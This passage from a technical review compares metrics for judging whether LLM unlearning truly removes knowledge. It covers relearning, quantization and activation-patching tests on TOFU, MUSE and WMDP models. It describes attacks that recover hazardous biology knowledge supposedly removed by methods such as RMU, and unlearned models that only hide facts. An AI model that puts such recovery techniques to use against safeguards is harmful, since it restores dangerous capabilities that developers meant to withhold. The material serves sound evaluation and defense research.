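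The worst case can also be too strict a standard. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that dangerous information be hard enough to reach, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more access than RMU's designers had planned for. An attack that alters internal states matters less if a company keeps its weights private, but fine-tuning still matters if the company offers it to customers, as Li and colleagues assumed in their main scenario.

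An evaluator can make a failed attack more informative by first trying it on a model known to contain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by training only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then training only the second half to suppress some of them, so the facts stayed in the weights. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and their attack quickly raised it to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model was meant to keep. If an attack can recover knowledge hidden this way, its failure on another model is some evidence against hidden knowledge, but only knowledge hidden in a similar way.

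## Which metrics hold up on models whose training data are known?

Evaluators can test a metric much as Deeb and Roger tested their attack, by applying it to models whose training data they know. Researchers have done this with facts about invented people. Extraction strength was the most reliable established metric in both studies of text models. Truth ratios and membership inference distinguished well between models that had learned the facts and models that had not, but they often missed knowledge that came back when someone compressed an unlearned model or trained it further. Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP has the same weakness. Nobody appears to have compared metrics in this way on hazardous knowledge.

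### How OpenUnlearning tests a metric

In the OpenUnlearning paper of June 2025, Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters. The target facts were TOFU's 400 question-and-answer pairs on 20 invented authors. All the metrics ran from 0 to 1, and higher scores indicated more knowledge.

Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it separates models that learned the facts from models that did not. They trained 30 models with the facts and 30 without. A metric might separate the two groups just by detecting the wording of TOFU's answers, so they taught some models the facts through paraphrases or biographies instead. They trained some of the models without the facts on wrong answers to the same questions, or on celebrity biographies. They measured faithfulness as AUC, the chance that a random model with the facts scores higher than a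 random model without them. ROUGE's faithfulness was 0.79, so it would rank about one in five such pairs in the wrong order.

A metric counts as robust in this test if a low score remains believable after someone disturbs the model. The test covered about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. For each metric, it excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general utility and models whose scores still looked like those of a model with the facts. That left models that a developer relying on the metric might release.

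To test relearning, they trained each model once through the 400 forgotten questions. Any model would learn something from this, so they gave a retrained reference model the same training and compared the two:

relearning robustness = rise in the retrained model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score, with a maximum of 1

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, the result is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The unlearned model recovered the facts twice as fast as a model that had not been trained on them before, so the unlearned model's low score before this training was misleading.

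They also tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give this formula for a block of weights:

stored weight = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

With N = 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.8, the rounding step Δ is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values round to different numbers.

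Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because researchers try not to damage the rest of the model. MUSE's highest learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is one thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. On MUSE, Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it. Larger training steps reduced this recovery but could harm the models' other abilities.

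Quantization adds no information about the forgotten facts, so a rise in score suggests that the model had them all along. Dorna and colleagues therefore measure quantization robustness as the score before compression divided by the score after it, again with a maximum of 1. (Their paper prints the fraction the other way up, but its explanation says that a rise should count against the metric.)

### What the comparison found

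The robustness column in this table is the harmonic mean of the quantization and relearning columns. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is high only when both are high.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
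| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength ranked first overall. Wang and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with a different criterion. They checked whether scores before and after an attack were linearly related across many unlearned models, so that the attack roughly preserved the models' order.

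A metric's robustness means little unless the metric is also faithful, because a metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust but useless. The probability of a paraphrased answer, for example, was almost perfectly robust to relearning but was the least faithful of the twelve metrics.

The table reports a version of the truth ratio that Dorna and colleagues adapted to measure knowledge. They did not include TOFU's forget quality in this comparison, so the truth ratio's high faithfulness does not show that forget quality is also faithful.

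### A weakness that multiple choice shares

These results are a good reason not to accept a low truth ratio or membership score as proof of removal, but a weaker reason to replace those metrics with multiple-choice accuracy, which Dorna and colleagues did not include. On WMDP's biology questions, training on ten harmless examples restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU. If a filtered model gained little from the same ten examples, the accuracy metric would score very badly on the relearning test.

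Part of the problem lies in the unlearning methods, because a method that only hides facts can still score well on any metric based on outputs. Safety evaluators who attack a model before measuring its accuracy could also calculate its truth ratio or extraction strength after the attack. Dorna and colleagues recommend such attacks for a final audit before release, because the attacks require computing power and access to the weights that an outside auditor may not have.

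Leaving out privacy metrics can also change which unlearning method looks best. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU by forgetting and general utility, gradient difference came first with 0.87 out of 1. When they added membership inference, gradient difference came last with less than 0.01. It scored 0.97 for forgetting, while a retrained model scored 0.31, and this over-unlearning counts against it for privacy but not necessarily for safety.

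### Copying internal states between models

A metric based on a model's internal states might detect knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) proposed the Unlearning Depth Score, which needs the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model.

The evaluator gives the original model a question with its correct answer and records the log probability of the answer's key words, such as an author's genre. In a step called activation patching, the evaluator then runs the retrained model on the same text, copies its activations at one layer into the original model, and runs the original model's remaining layers. If the log probability falls sharply, the original model had information at that layer that the retrained model lacks. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and keeps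 those where the fall exceeds 0.05.

Next, the evaluator copies in the unlearned model's activations instead. If they lower the log probability as much as the retrained model's did, the knowledge has gone from that layer. If nothing changes, the original model can still read the answer from them. The score for one question is:

depth score = Σ [ fall with retrained model × erased share ] ÷ Σ fall with retrained model

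A layer's erased share is the fall caused by the unlearned model's activations divided by the fall caused by the retrained model's, limited to between 0 and 1. The depth score is the average of these shares over the layers that the evaluator kept, weighted by the retrained model's falls. For example, if the retrained model's activations cause falls of 0.5 and 1.5 at two layers, and the unlearned model's cause falls of 0.1 and 0.6, the erased shares are 0.2 and 0.4, and the depth score is 0.35. The model's score is the average over all questions, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is erased to the retrained model's level.

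Lee, Kim and Jo compared this score with 19 other metrics, using the same kinds of model pool and 150 unlearned models. It came first with 0.97 for faithfulness, 0.93 for robustness and 0.95 overall. Extraction strength scored 0.88 overall, the best result for a metric that uses only outputs.

The depth score can detect knowledge that the logit lens, a method that translates each layer's activations directly into words, misses. For a model that had learned to refuse a question whose answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens measured erasure at 0.80, while the depth score was only 0.21. Unlearning had changed how the middle layers represented the answer, so the logit lens could not translate it, but the original model's later layers could still use it. In another model, trained to say "I don't know", the depth score averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type.

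Lee, Kim and Jo also changed the robustness formulas. Those of Dorna and colleagues count only rises against a metric, so ROUGE loses nothing when compression makes a model write badly and its score drops. The new formulas penalise changes in either direction:

quantization robustness = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (after + before)

relearning robustness = 1 − |unlearned rise − retrained rise| ÷ (|unlearned rise| + |retrained rise|)

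If the unlearned model's score rises by 0.1 and the retrained model's by 0.3, the old relearning formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.5. The new formula's lower result suits a privacy test, in which the two models should behave alike. The old formula is a better fit for safety tests because slower relearning is desirable there.

The new formulas do not explain all the differences between the studies. Min-K%'s quantization score was 0.48 in the earlier study and 0.92 in this one, but on the same models the new formula could raise an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65. Dorna and colleagues had quantized models unlearned at a low learning rate, and compression restores the most knowledge in such models, so the choice of models may account for much of the gap.

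The depth score cannot show over-unlearning because it is capped at 1. It also requires a retrained model, although leaving that model out hardly changed the ranking of the 150 unlearned models. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that developers could use the score in place of repeated stress tests because relearning and quantization barely change it. That would be premature for safety, since the score can stay stable while a model regains the removed answers. Evaluators would first need to know that models with high scores relearn slowly.

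*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should compare the internals of unlearned and retrained models when the goal is to remove the forget set's influence. It also argues that output metrics are still useful for measuring what someone without access to the weights could obtain.

### Does the pattern extend to models that read images?

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that processes both images and text, using a privacy benchmark built from personal profiles. The table gives faithfulness and then relearning robustness for each study.

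| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95, 0.43 | 0.95, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.99 |
| ROUGE | 0.79, 0.48 | 0.72, 0.20 | 0.87, 0.96 |
| Min-K% | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.91, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.77 | Not tested |

Only the weakness of Min-K% under relearning appears in all three. The truth ratio and ROUGE were unstable in the text models but very stable here. BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, had the best overall score, 0.95. A metric's robustness therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the data and the unlearning methods, and evaluators should not treat the TOFU ranking as general.

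Of the thirteen metrics, classification accuracy is the most like an exam score. It was robust, but its faithfulness was only 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. This is a reason not to assume that accuracy is a safe choice, although the test questions were about people's profiles, and WMDP's questions may separate models better.

### No equivalent test for hazardous knowledge

Both text studies compared metrics on models of about one billion parameters, using facts about invented authors. Lee, Kim and Jo checked their depth score on models of up to eight billion parameters, but again only on TOFU. The models learned these facts during fine-tuning, not in their original training. OpenUnlearning's software can run WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of metrics.

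Feng and colleagues came closest. They took 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects and searched for short prompts that made a model answer correctly. They tested the original Zephyr-7B and versions unlearned with RMU and NPO. When the models only had to rank the four answer letters, the search was slightly less likely to succeed on both unlearned versions than on the original. When the models had to write the answer, the search was less likely to succeed after RMU but tended to be more likely to succeed after NPO. The choice of format can therefore reverse a conclusion about NPO, but without models known to lack the knowledge, this experiment cannot show which format is right.

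The filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues could partly fill this gap. An evaluator could check which metrics best separate the two kinds of model, then use a filtered model as the reference in the relearning formula. The collection also includes models trained on false biology documents, similar to the TOFU models that learned wrong answers. But it has far fewer than 60 models, all of the same size and basic design, so it would give only a rough estimate of faithfulness.

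### Stress tests in privacy and copyright evaluation

Compliance researchers have adopted the tests that safety researchers rely on. In October 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* described relearning as a frequently used evaluation. The TOFU and MUSE code pages now direct users to OpenUnlearning, which includes relearning and quantization tests. *PrivUn* (2026) tests the removal of private information under three kinds of attack.

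These researchers often recalculate their own scores after the attack. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with relearning built in, uses ROUGE-L to compare a model's answers with those it gave before unlearning. The scores rose for all three methods tested, even after training on text barely related to the forgotten subject. Some of that rise may only mean that the models had started writing normal sentences again. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeats MUSE's memorization tests after 4-bit quantization. The knowledge score for the paper's method rose from 19.4 to 28.8 out of 100 on the forgotten news articles but fell on the Harry Potter novels.

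In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) propose making forget-set accuracy after 4-bit quantization a standard compliance metric, because a regulator might audit a model at full precision while the company runs a compressed version. In their TOFU tests, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 0.8% after unlearning with gradient difference, but rose to 15.1% after simulated 4-bit quantization. The models stored what they had learned in small sets of added weights. When Khan and Sohel merged these into the main model before compressing it, the forgotten answers did not return.

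Khan and Sohel's results also show why a stress test needs controls. They call 8-bit quantization harmless because accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget was zero for every method. But NPO had barely unlearned anything before quantization, which cut its accuracy from 63.6% to zero. Harmless compression would have left it near 63.6%, so the simulated quantization probably damaged the models. Khan and Sohel also propose an unlearning method that passes their 4-bit test, but it leaves accuracy at 4.5% on questions about authors the model should remember, compared with 52% for gradient ascent.

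Some safety researchers now use graded scores with the same attacks. *RepSelect* (2026) applies quantization and relearning to models that have unlearned WMDP's biology material, then measures the probability the models give to the answers. This measure is closer to TOFU's approach than to the usual exam score. For RepSelect's own method, neither quantization nor training on general text raised the measure by more than 0.1 points. Training on texts chosen for relearning was at least as strong as any other attack against every method tested.
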